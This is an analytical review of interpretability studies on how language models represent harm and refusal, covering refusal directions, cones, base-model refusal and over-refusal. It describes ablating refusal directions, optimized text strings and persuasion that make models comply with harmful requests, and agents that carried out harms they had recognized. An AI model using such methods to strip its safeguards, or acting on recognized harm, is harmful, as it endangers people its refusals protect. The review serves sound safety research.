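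Two other results support the separation without relying on this question. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions changed their behavior but had little effect on the harm signal. Zhao and colleagues also built a classifier from that signal and tested it on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past a model's refusals. With Qwen2, it reached 75% accuracy, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's separate model for detecting unsafe content. Qwen2's activations often still indicated that a request was harmful when the model failed to refuse it.

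They also found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. Many signals of harm could therefore feed into one refusal direction.

### How harm leads to refusal

Separate signals can still be causally connected. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such a connection in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they started with SAE features closely aligned with the refusal direction and kept those with the largest estimated effect on refusal.

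Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. The researchers classed these as refusal features and the rest, which were specific to some categories, as harm features. Suppressing the refusal features reduced refusal far more than suppressing harm features from other categories. In Llama, suppressing only the harm features did little to stop refusals.

Suppressing the harm features did, however, reduce the activity of the refusal features, by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing 100 times as many random features reduced it by 5% and 19%. The probability that the model would begin its answer with "I", as in "I cannot help", also fell much more when the harm features were suppressed than when the random ones were. This is good evidence that recognizing harm contributes to refusal. But about half of the refusal activity remained, so refusal must have other sources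 too, possibly including harm features that the search missed.

The search probably missed some harm features, because Yeo and colleagues considered only features close to the refusal direction. They also separated harm from refusal indirectly, by how many categories shared a feature. A feature for harm in general would appear in every category, so they would have counted it as a refusal feature.

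Their results on disguised requests suggest that the separation is cleaner in some models than in others. They compared harmful requests whose wording had kept the model from refusing with plainly worded versions that it refused. In Llama, the disguise reduced refusal feature activity by 40% and harm feature activity by only 10%. In Gemma, the reductions were 73% and 49%, so the disguise seems to have weakened both.

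Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, also found differences between models. They extracted a recognition vector while disabling the attention heads most important for refusal, so that the vector would contain as little refusal as possible. They then used it to steer three models on 100 ambiguous prompts, each with an innocent and a harmful reading.

| Model | Prompts it treated as harmful | Of these, prompts it refused |
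|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 74 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96 | 90 |

In Llama, the vector usually led to an answer based on the harmful reading, with a warning attached. Wu, Xie and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models can recognize harm without refusing. The evidence is strong for Llama, but in Mistral and Qwen the same intervention usually did cause refusal, which contradicts their broader claim that steering recognition does not trigger refusal. A simpler account that fits all three models is that recognizing harm contributes to refusal, more strongly in some models than in others.

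The connection also seems to form gradually over the layers. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B differ most in the late layers. *SafeDepth* (2026) studied models that adjust the amount of computation for each token. In one pair of cases, a probe at layer 16 clearly identified the prompt as harmful, but changing a single decision about a later layer switched the model from refusal to compliance in one case and from compliance to refusal in the other.

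AI agents show a similar gap in their behavior. *SEAM* (2026) gave computer-using agents tasks in which one of the pages included a note about a person that was a reason not to complete the task. When asked directly about the same pages, the models reported the note correctly in 84% to 95% of tasks. When they acted on the pages, they carried out between 18% and 51% of the harms. In 81% to 89% of those cases, the same model had said that the action should be stopped. The experiment shows that recognizing harm is not enough to make a model refuse, but it can't show where the failure occurs because it didn't look at activations.

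Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found that refusing a dangerous request and declining to answer for lack of knowledge involve similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were closest. That similarity would be hard to explain if the direction represented only harm.

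The evidence suggests that the direction Arditi and colleagues found is closer to "refuse" than to "harmful", though it probably contains some of both. If so, ablating it would interrupt a late step in the process and leave much of the earlier recognition of harm in place.

### Refusal before chat training

*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that language models refuse some harmful requests even before chat training, when they have learned only to predict text. Three of these base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were already responding to something about the harmful ones. These results suggest that refusal does not come entirely from chat training. If it did, it might be a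 small addition to the model, and so easier to remove.

Adding the refusal direction also made the base models of Qwen and Gemma refuse more, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. Ablating it almost ended their refusals. Chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

One objection is that the base models may have learned to refuse from the output of chat models. The training data for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 was collected after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and could have included its refusals. LLaMA 1's web data is older, yet that model also refused about half of the harmful requests. Kissane later found that Pythia 12B, trained on a public text collection called the Pile, refused 13%, although it often wrote nonsense. Developers can also deliberately include safety behavior in pretraining, which in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026)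 reduced the success rate of attacks on a base model from 9.89% to as little as 1.01%. A newer base model that refuses may therefore already have had some form of safety training.

Base models also contain information about harm, even when their architecture is different. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined five base versions of Mamba, a type of language model without attention. Linear probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with scores of 0.89 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The prompts had matching surface wording, and a probe that used only surface features scored 0.54 in the 7B model.

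That control matters because harmful prompts are easy to detect from their vocabulary. In *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, an informal, exploratory study of Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace found that directions from a nearly untrained version of the model already scored about 0.9. The scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 when they reworded the test prompts. They also steered the finished chat model with directions from different stages of training. Directions from late in pretraining had modest effects on refusal, and those from after the start of chat training had much stronger ones. Information about harmfulness may therefore be present before chat training gives it much effect on refusal.

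LLaMA 1 provides the clearest evidence that chat training can change the refusal mechanism itself. Adding a refusal direction made the base model refuse more, but ablating one made no significant difference, so its refusals may not depend on a single direction. In Vicuna 7B, a chat model built from LLaMA 1, ablating a direction taken from Vicuna's own activations ended refusals, while ablating the base model's direction did not. Here, the single direction that controls refusal seems to have appeared only with chat training. Kissane and colleagues note, however, that LLaMA 1 was also weaker than the other two models, which could explain some of the difference.

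## Several refusal directions and refusal cones

Arditi and colleagues calculated their refusal direction by averaging activations, which gives only one candidate for each layer and token position. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues instead searched for any direction with the right effects. They found many in each model and concluded that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. Their experiments are good evidence that one direction doesn't fully describe refusal, but weaker evidence that the mechanisms are independent.

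### Searching for a direction

The search starts with a random vector and improves it by gradient descent, which makes repeated small changes that reduce a loss, a number that is lower the better the vector works. The model's weights stay fixed. The loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

L = w₁L_ablation + w₂L_addition + w₃L_retain

The ablation loss is low if the model answers harmful requests once the direction is ablated. The addition loss is low if the model refuses harmless requests when the direction is added. Both depend on how much probability the model gives to a target text, which is an answer for the ablation loss and a refusal for the addition loss. The retain loss is low if ablation barely changes the model's predictions on harmless requests.

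Wollschläger and colleagues tested seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Ablating the optimized direction stopped refusals about as often as ablating the difference-in-means direction, with success rates within 2.3 percentage points in every model. The optimized direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by less.

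They also varied the weights on the first two losses in Llama 3 8B. With a balanced mix, ablating the resulting direction made the model comply with more than 80% of harmful requests. When they trained a direction only to cause refusal, ablating it made the model comply with 20%. A vector can therefore be sufficient to cause refusal without being necessary for most of the model's own refusals.

### From a direction to a cone

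Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It has N basis vectors, which are orthogonal and of length one, and it contains every mixture of them with non-negative weights:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one λᵢ > 0

With two basis vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane. The weights can't be negative because −b₁ would push the model away from refusal. The basis vectors must be orthogonal so that the search doesn't return nearly the same vector several times. The researchers applied the three losses to both the basis vectors and random mixtures of them, so that directions inside the cone also had to perform well, not just those along its edges.

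The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in all three model families. They tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and ablating each one separately. As the dimension increased, the weakest directions became much less effective, and in Gemma 2 2B this drop was clear at five dimensions. When the search found no basis whose vectors were all effective, the researchers kept the basis whose sampled directions worked best on average. A five-dimensional cone may therefore contain directions that hardly affect refusal, even though the definition requires every direction in the cone to control it.

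Among four Qwen 2.5 models, performance fell faster in the smaller ones as the cone's dimension increased. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have room for more distinct directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 coordinates in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. But 1,536 coordinates are more than enough for five orthogonal directions, so the limit more likely comes from how the model uses its activations than from having too few coordinates.

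They also tested whether directions in a cone complement one another. For each harmful request, they sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B and counted only the most effective one. This worked better than ablating a single optimized direction and randomly sampling the same number of answers, although the advantage disappeared with many samples. They concluded that different directions capture different aspects of refusal.

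### A cone around one direction

A cone can exist even if the model uses only one direction to decide whether to refuse. Suppose a network refuses whenever the first coordinate of its activation is at least 0.6. A typical harmful request produces (1, 0) and a harmless one (0, 0). Now take two orthogonal basis vectors, one on each side of the first axis:

b₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and b₂ = (0.71, −0.71)

Adding either vector to (0, 0) raises the first coordinate to 0.71, so the network refuses. Ablating either one from (1, 0) reduces that coordinate to 0.5, so the network complies. Any mixture of the two with positive weights points closer to the first axis and works at least as well. The network therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though its decision depends only on the first coordinate.

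In the same network, directions can also seem to complement one another. If a harmful request produces (1, 0.3), ablating b₁ leaves (0.35, −0.35) and the network complies, but ablating b₂ leaves (0.65, 0.65) and it still refuses. If a request produces (1, −0.3), the network complies when b₂ is ablated and refuses when b₁ is. Choosing the better direction for each request therefore helps, even though ablating either one interferes with the same decision.

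This simple picture also predicts that the weakest directions become less effective in larger cones. Ablating a basis vector removes a share of the decision signal equal to the square of the vector's cosine similarity with the decision direction. For orthogonal vectors, these squares add up to at most 1. In a cone with N orthogonal basis vectors, at least one therefore removes no more than 1/N of the signal, which is half in two dimensions and a fifth in five.

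Addition should weaken less, because its effect depends on the cosine, not its square. With five equally aligned vectors, the cosine is 1/√5, or about 0.45, and a larger α can compensate. Wollschläger and colleagues did find that causing refusal was easier than ending it, and that most directions could still cause refusal even in high-dimensional cones. A real model is not linear, so these calculations don't prove that a single direction lies at the center of each cone, but they do mean that finding a cone is not enough to establish several mechanisms.

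*Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) describes a method that learns to rotate activations without using an estimate of the refusal direction. The rotations controlled refusal and moved activations far from that direction. According to the paper, this doesn't show that refusal has more than one dimension, because any two directions chosen separately in a space of 3,584 dimensions are likely to be almost orthogonal.

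### Orthogonal but not independent

Orthogonality guarantees that ablating one direction leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point in the network. If r and v are orthogonal and v has length one, then

rᵀ(x − vvᵀx) = rᵀx

But later layers can read v and write to r, so the component along r can depend on the component along v even though the two directions are orthogonal. Suppose an early layer produces a component of 1 along v, and a later layer copies that value to r. If v is ablated before the later layer reads it, that layer copies 0 instead, and the component along r is also 0.

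Wollschläger and colleagues looked for this kind of dependence by optimizing a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. On 128 harmful requests, they measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the activations at every layer, with and without ablating the other direction. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. If v simply fed into r, ablating v would weaken r, but ablating r would not weaken v. The result therefore suggests that later layers use both directions and write to both.

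They therefore introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. To find such directions, they added a fourth loss that penalizes any change in these similarities. They applied this loss to the tokens of the harmful requests, and only over the first 90% of layers because including the last layers restricted the output too much.

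The search found several directions that were independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each generally had less effect on refusal than the one before, though all had more effect than random vectors. The decline could mean that only a few independent directions contribute to refusal, or that each new constraint makes the search harder.

In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers also ablated these directions together. The success rate rose with each added direction, exceeded that of the difference-in-means direction at four, and improved little after that. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers produced no such improvement. The independent directions therefore seem to contain something that averaging missed, and not just the same signal from other layers.

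This is better evidence than the cones provide. If all of refusal passed through the difference-in-means direction, an independent direction could not affect it. But several independent directions can still contribute to one decision. In the toy network, ablating b₁ from (1, 0) leaves the component along b₂ at 0.71, and ablating both removes the signal. The definition uses cosine similarities, but the result would be nearly the same if the activation also had a large component unrelated to refusal, because ablation would then barely change the activation's length.

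The researchers also tested whether input text could affect the first independent direction by optimizing strings to suppress it when appended to harmful requests. With these strings, the model complied 36% of the time, about as often as when the direction was ablated. This shows that text can affect the direction. But the optimization also rewarded compliance itself, so the result doesn't show that suppressing the direction caused the compliance, or that the model uses the direction when responding to ordinary requests.

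### Series or parallel

Ablating two directions separately and then together can help distinguish stages in series from parallel routes. Here are the predictions for three simple arrangements of directions A and B:

| Arrangement | Ablate only A | Ablate only B | Ablate both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feeds B, and B causes refusal | refusal ends | refusal ends | refusal ends |
| A and B are redundant, and either is enough | refusal survives | refusal survives | refusal ends |
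| A and B add up, and refusal needs a certain total | some refusals end | some refusals end | more refusals end |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* gives examples from real transformers of a later attention head that depends on an earlier one, and of a backup head that can do the same job as another head.

If ablating either direction ends refusal, both are necessary and neither can replace the other. That is a problem for the strongest reading of "independent mechanisms", in which each mechanism could produce refusal without the others. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means direction alone made the model comply with about 79% of harmful requests, so the independent directions that were still available were not enough to sustain most refusals.

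A model may have several refusal directions because it processes a request in successive stages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a clear separation by depth in a multilingual model. The signal that distinguished harmful from harmless requests was strongest at layer 9, while the change in activations that accompanied refusal was about 37 times larger at layer 18 than at layer 4. The absolute cosine similarity between the two directions never exceeded 0.10, so nearly orthogonal directions can belong to successive stages. This alone doesn't prove that the first stage causes the second, but Yeo and colleagues found such a causal link in two other models.

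The representationally independent directions don't fit a simple series, because if A fed B, ablating A would weaken B, which the definition rules out. Ablating each direction has a partial effect and ablating several together has a larger one, which fits the third arrangement better. The directions could still be inputs to a single mechanism. For example, if a model refuses when a total signal reaches a threshold, removing part of the signal ends the borderline refusals, and removing more ends others. The success rate then rises with each ablation even though the model makes only one decision.

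In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found refusal directions arranged partly in parallel and partly in series. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests disguised in various ways, then broke the resulting change in its activations into orthogonal directions. Removing the largest direction at layer 25 stopped the trained model from refusing. Removing a much smaller one at layer 14 ended refusal only for requests disguised with an imaginary scenario and an instruction to open cheerfully.

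Other small directions responded to fictional framing or mentions of ChatGPT. Pan and colleagues traced contributions backward through the network and estimated that some of these directions strengthened the dominant direction and others weakened it. Several detectors therefore seem to work in parallel and feed a common later stage. However, the training data came from a limited set of known disguises, which may have led the model to learn a separate detector for each. Models with broader safety training may be organized differently.

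### How much the optimization proves

Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they optimized all their directions on the same target outputs, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They generated those targets with the original difference-in-means direction, ablating it to get answers and adding it to get refusals. The search therefore favored directions that reproduce the original one's effects. It may have missed mechanisms that produce other kinds of refusal, and it may have selected directions that reach the same later stage by different paths.

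Gradient descent may also find many directions that disrupt the same mechanism. As with directions trained for patching, optimization can exaggerate an effect or create a pathway the model does not normally use. The retain loss guards against general damage on harmless requests, but it doesn't require that the model normally use the direction when it refuses. Random vectors are a weak control because they haven't been optimized.

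Results for the independent directions also varied widely between runs, so the researchers trained five candidates for each direction and kept the most effective. The evidence for a small set of distinct mechanisms would be stronger if repeated searches, using targets from different sources, found the same directions.

### How many directions are needed

Later studies disagree about how much it helps to use more than one direction. Wang and colleagues compared sets of one, two, three and five directions in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction gave nearly as much control as the larger sets.

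They built the directions with three methods. All three methods worked in Qwen and two worked in Llama, which they interpret as support for several distinct refusal directions. But one method is equivalent to difference-in-means when it returns a single direction, and another may return nearly the same vector because it doesn't subtract the average difference first. The third method does subtract it, so its success is better evidence of a distinct direction, but it worked only in Qwen.

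Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tested cones on Qwen 2.5 7B and on Qwen 3 models that reason before they answer. Ablating five cone directions instead of one raised the success rate by only 3 to 5 percentage points in three models. In Qwen 3 8B, the rate rose from 23% to 34%, while ablating the difference-in-means direction gave 7%. A different way of choosing directions raised the rate in that model from 20% with one direction to 73% with five, but reached only 19% with five in the 14B model.

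The extra directions seem to be specific to refusal. Ablating up to ten random directions in the 8B and 14B models had no effect on refusal, and the 8B model kept its score on a general knowledge test after several of the chosen directions were ablated. But most of the extra directions could not cause refusal in the 8B model. Adding the second sometimes caused refusal but soon made the output incoherent, and adding the third, fourth or fifth had little or no effect. These directions may contribute to refusal without being able to trigger it, so they don't meet the definition of a refusal cone. Winninger notes that the success rates depend heavily on the model used to judge the answers.

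Extra directions can be useful without being orthogonal. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, found that ablating several closely related directions together suppressed refusal more than ablating one.

### What a cone means for localization

Cones provide little evidence about whether refusal is readable, since the researchers chose the directions for how they affect the output, not how well they predict it. Separate evidence suggests that refusal can be read from many directions. In the model that Pan and colleagues trained, the best of 100 orthogonal directions at each layer was nearly as accurate as a probe, although almost orthogonal to it.

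A refusal cone strengthens the case that refusal is controllable, because a researcher can control it with any one of many vectors. But this also leaves no particular reason to regard the chosen vector, rather than another in the cone, as the model's own representation of refusal.

A five-dimensional cone spans a tiny part of a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, so the signal that controls refusal may be simple. But the cone's dimension doesn't show how many attention heads and MLPs write to those directions or read from them, so it remains open whether refusal depends on only a small part of the model.

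The results count most against the claim that refusal can be cleanly removed. A developer who erases one direction may leave other contributions to refusal in place, as the joint ablations in Gemma 2 2B suggest. Erasing every known direction wouldn't guarantee removal either, because Wollschläger and colleagues can't rule out undiscovered regions that also control refusal.

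## Refusals given for different reasons, and what one direction leaves behind

The experiments so far mostly concern refusals of harmful requests. Models also decline requests they can't carry out, such as transcribing a recording they don't have, and requests too vague to answer. They decline some requests because they were instructed to, and refuse some harmless ones by mistake, which researchers call over-refusal. A direction that controls refusals of harmful requests might not affect any of these other refusals.

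Two groups of researchers tested in 2026 whether one direction controls refusals given for different reasons. One group computed a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal and concluded that all eleven work as the same control. The other, Wang and colleagues, found that one direction controls refusals of harmful requests, but that even five directions fail to control refusals that follow an instruction. The two groups compared very different examples, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

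### Directions for eleven categories

The eleven-category study covered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Seven categories concern content a developer's policy might forbid, such as hate speech or help with crimes. The other four are unanswerable requests: questions that treat the model as a human, incomplete requests, questions with no definite answer, and tasks the model cannot do, such as drawing a picture. For each category, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction from requests the model should decline and harmless requests.

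In Gemma, a typical pair of directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to 0.6, with a median of 0.57. But the values ranged from −0.06 to 0.92, and the directions formed two groups, one for content-policy categories and one for unanswerable ones. Similarity averaged 0.71 within the first group, 0.64 within the second, and 0.42 between them. The choice of prompts doesn't explain these differences, because directions recomputed from other prompts in the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.97.

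A similarity of about 0.5 is weaker evidence of a shared refusal signal than it seems. Ten of the eleven categories took their harmless prompts from the same pool, so the researchers subtracted nearly the same average each time. Suppose two categories have average activations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which have a cosine similarity of 0, and the harmless prompts average (0, 0, 1). The two directions are then (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), and their cosine similarity is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. They are similar only because the same harmless average was subtracted from both. The one category with its own harmless prompts had an average similarity of 0.12 to the unanswerable categories, compared with 0.24 to 0.64 for the other content-policy categories.

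The researchers call this category "over-refusal", but the name is misleading. Its prompts come from XSTest, a dataset that mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about annihilating bed bugs. According to the study's appendix, the direction is the average for the dangerous requests minus the average for the harmless ones, so it is a direction for correct refusals.

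In a separate analysis, the researchers compared harmless requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12 with the direction for refused harmful requests. This is strikingly low given that both directions subtract the average for answered harmless requests, which should have made them more alike.

### Refusal and over-refusal rise together

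The researchers then added each direction to the models' activations. At the highest strength, Gemma refused at least 98% of harmful requests whichever direction they used, but also refused 88% to 100% of harmless ones. Llama refused 65% to 100% of harmful requests and 70% to 100% of harmless ones. The researchers concluded that the directions act as one control, with nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones.

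Similar results at high strength don't prove that the directions use the same mechanism. Any vector that points partly toward refusal will push harmless requests past the threshold for refusal if it is applied strongly enough, and a poorly aligned vector needs more strength. In Gemma, the directions for unanswerable requests did need more strength than the others before the model refused nearly everything.

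Lower strengths are a better test of whether a direction can be selective, but the study's text and tables are inconsistent about them. The researchers state that the models refused half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones before steering, because they had built the test set that way. But Llama's table starts at 44% for harmful requests and 26% for harmless ones. In Gemma's table, the refusal rates at the weakest steering are 89% to 97% for harmful requests and 20% to 29% for harmless ones, though steering toward refusal should not have lowered the harmless rate from 50%. Gemma probably refused most of the harmful requests before steering, in which case stronger steering mainly added refusals of harmless ones.

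In Llama, steering at low strength raised refusal of harmful requests by 2 to 16 percentage points and over-refusal by 4 to 8 points, depending on the direction. Some directions were therefore modestly selective at low strength, though not at high strength.

The steered models also gave different reasons for refusing, depending on the direction. In a test of 25 harmful requests, all of Gemma's refusals cited its own limitations when it was steered with the direction for questions that treat the model as a human. With three of the content-policy directions, all its refusals cited safety or ethics. When asked for help stealing from an old woman, the model steered with the direction for incomplete requests replied that it didn't understand. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for questions that treat the model as a human most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

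The directions might have captured the topic of the prompts instead of the reason for refusing. To test this, the researchers rewrote prompts to keep the topic but call for another kind of refusal, then recomputed the directions. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites toward safety slightly raised the number of safety refusals, from 26 to between 30 and 33. The other two rewrites did not increase the intended kind of refusal. Only one of the six rewrites therefore gives strong evidence that topic and reason are separable.

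### What ablation leaves behind

In another test, the researchers ablated a single safety direction in Gemma and measured how many refusals survived in each category, using 47 requests per category that the model normally refused. No more than 15% of refusals survived in any content-policy category, compared with 34% to 45% in the four unanswerable ones. According to the appendix, the direction was the same for every category, although one of the study's tables presents the results as if the researchers had ablated eleven different directions.

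In the researchers' summary, the surviving refusal rate for unanswerable requests is about 30% to 50% in all three models, but their table shows lower rates for incomplete requests, at 11% in Llama and 15% in Qwen. Some safety refusals also survived in Llama, including 43% in one content-policy category. Because the researchers chose the prompts by Gemma's behavior, Llama and Qwen may never have refused some of them, which would make the surviving rates for those two models too low.

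The models also refused almost no harmless requests after ablation. Gemma had already answered all the harmless requests in this test before ablation, so the result doesn't show that ablation corrects over-refusal.

A further test pooled requests from all eleven categories and compared several directions. One was a safety direction from WildGuardMix, a dataset of prompts with safety labels. Others were general directions, meant to work on every kind of refusal. The table gives the share of refusals that ended after ablation:

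| Model | WildGuardMix safety direction | Best general direction | Best general direction, content-policy requests | Best general direction, unanswerable requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 12.5% | 87.1% | 92.4% | 75.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 69.5% | 78.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.8% | 81.1% | 96.9% | 40.6% |

The first column is hard to reconcile with the earlier test. In Gemma, the WildGuardMix direction ended only 2.5% of content-policy refusals, but the safety direction in the category test ended nearly all of them. The researchers must have used a different direction in the two tests or applied the same one differently.

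A direction estimated from many kinds of refusal may succeed where a narrow one fails. The results for Gemma support this. Its best general direction came from requests that the model clearly refused, drawn from all eleven categories, while no direction from a single category ended more than 14.1% of refusals. Llama's best direction came from a similar mixture.

In Qwen, however, the direction that ended 87.1% of refusals and the one that ended 12.5% both came from WildGuardMix alone. The reason for the difference is unclear, but it can't be the number of categories. Directions from all eleven categories ended between 27% and 51% of refusals on average, depending on how the researchers chose the requests, while the XSTest direction, which comes from a single category, ended 91.8%. The harmless prompts may matter as much as the refused ones, since XSTest's harmless prompts are unusually close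 to its harmful ones.

The figures for Llama and Gemma are also the best of five attempts, which averaged 65.5% and 78.9%. According to the caption to Llama's results, the test prompts were ones that a Qwen model refused. Llama might have answered some of them without any intervention, which would also make its figure too high.

### How one decision can give both results

A simple example shows how adding any of the directions can cause refusal, even though ablating most of them doesn't end it. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, where the first is a signal to refuse and the other two encode the reason. An unsafe request produces (1, 1, 0), an incomplete request produces (1, 0, 1), and a harmless request produces (0, 0, 0). The model refuses if the first coordinate is at least 0.4.

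The directions for the two kinds of refusal are then (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding either one to a harmless request raises the first coordinate to 1, so both cause over-refusal, each with its own reason. Ablating the unsafe direction from an unsafe request leaves (0, 0, 0), so the model no longer refuses. Ablating it from an incomplete request leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the model still refuses. The average of the two directions is (1, 0.5, 0.5). Ablating this average leaves a first coordinate of 0 for both requests, so both refusals end.

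In this example, averaging across refusals given for different reasons works better because it partly cancels the parts specific to each reason and keeps the part they share. The real results fit this pattern less closely, particularly in Qwen, but they can be explained without assuming a separate decision for each kind of refusal.

The eleven-category study reaches a similar conclusion using SAE features. The researchers ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000 for each category. At the three layers they examined, 591, 517 and 421 features appeared in all eleven lists. The researchers interpret these features as a shared core, to which each category adds its own features. The category-specific features included some for drawing, audio transcription and exact predictions of the future.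 A direction built from a small set of refusal features raised both refusal and over-refusal, while random features had a much weaker effect.

The size of the core is uncertain. The appendix also gives a second set of counts, 878, 893 and 882, but these conflict with its tables of pairwise overlaps. At the first of the three layers, one pair of categories shares only 787 features, so all eleven can't share 878. Part of the core may also reflect the shared pool of harmless prompts, since any feature inactive on those prompts is more likely to appear in every list. The features' names are unreliable too. One feature seemed to respond to missing input when the researchers looked at all the data, but to requests for malware when they looked only at the crime data.

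### Refusing because of an instruction

Wang and colleagues asked how many directions a researcher needs to control a behavior. They let S(k) be the share of answers that both change in the intended way and remain coherent when the researcher uses k directions. The steering dimensionality of the behavior is the number t for which

S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t

S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

Control should improve as the researcher adds directions up to t, then level off. Both conditions must hold for addition and for ablation.

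By this definition, refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Ablating one direction suppressed these refusals even when the prompt included an instruction to refuse harmful requests. In Llama-2 7B, by contrast, most of the effect disappeared under a system prompt that emphasized safety. But ablating the safety directions hardly affected refusals when the instruction was to refuse everything.

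The researchers then computed new directions for refusal in general from pairs of answers to the same harmless question, one that refuses and one that helps. Five of these directions were still not enough. In Llama, the effect of addition mostly leveled off after three directions with one method, but ablation failed however many directions were used. In Qwen, ablation changed refusals, but with three or more directions the answers started becoming incoherent, which lowered the score.

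In Llama, ablation never worked well enough to show a rise and then a plateau, so these results don't establish that refusing on instruction has more than five dimensions. The behavior may depend on many directions, or the method may have found the wrong ones. A search that optimizes directions for their effect, like the one Wollschläger and colleagues used for refusal cones, might find a single direction that averaging missed.

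The researchers also measured the two kinds of refusal differently. For harmful requests, they recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had answered, but for refusal in general they did so at the end of a complete answer. The second comparison captures the difference between having written a refusal and having written a helpful reply, which may not be what makes a model begin to refuse. Because the researchers changed both the kind of refusal and the kind of comparison, the experiment can't show which change accounts for the result.

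Each test set also had only 50 prompts, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The researchers sampled three answers per prompt, which reduces this error only partly. A small gain from a second or third direction would be hard to detect.

Refusal on instruction may also be harder to remove because later layers can still access the instruction after a researcher erases a refusal direction. Stopping the refusal might then require weakening the model's general ability to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for Qwen, where the loss of coherence may mean that the directions overlap with general abilities.

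### Whether refusal is one behavior

The two studies agree that a safety direction can leave other refusals in place, but differ on whether another single direction could cover them all. Even the best general directions left 24% to 59% of refusals of unanswerable requests in place, and they weren't tested on refusals that follow an instruction.

More closely matched prompts make the shared part of refusal look larger. Son and colleagues used 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. In each set, one prompt asked about something that doesn't exist, another asked for something sensitive, and the other two were minimally edited versions of these that the model could answer. The two refusal directions had a peak similarity of at least 0.70, well above the average of 0.42 between the two groups in the eleven-category study. Each refused prompt had its own control, so a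 shared pool of harmless prompts is a less likely explanation for the similarity. However, Son and colleagues kept only sets on which all their models behaved as intended, which excludes borderline cases.

One paper describes refusal as a process in which the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The direction common to both kinds of refusal favored words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two kinds separated legal and privacy terms from words about what information is available. The parts specific to each kind diverged mainly in the last layers.

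A classifier trained to detect refusals on safety grounds was 80% to 86% accurate on refusals for lack of knowledge, but one trained on refusals for lack of knowledge was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. A safety direction can therefore help researchers detect other refusals, even though ablating that direction often fails to remove them.

Results on over-refusal can depend heavily on the prompts used. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a question about making a poisonous gas. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for over-refusal and for harmful requests had a similarity of 0.41 with five tasks, but 0.67 with an extended set of twelve. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was 0.90. The single best direction in Llama accounted for 79.7% of the harmful-refusal directions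 across tasks but only 46.9% of the over-refusal directions. This gap was much smaller in the other models, at 4.3 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 6.2 in Gemma.

They also tested the trade-off in Llama. Ablating the direction for harmful requests reduced over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it also reduced refusal of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. An intervention tailored to each task reduced over-refusal to zero and refusal of harmful requests to 30%. The tailored method was more selective, but it still removed more than half of the refusals that developers want to keep. The over-refusal sample had only 48 cases, from two tasks.

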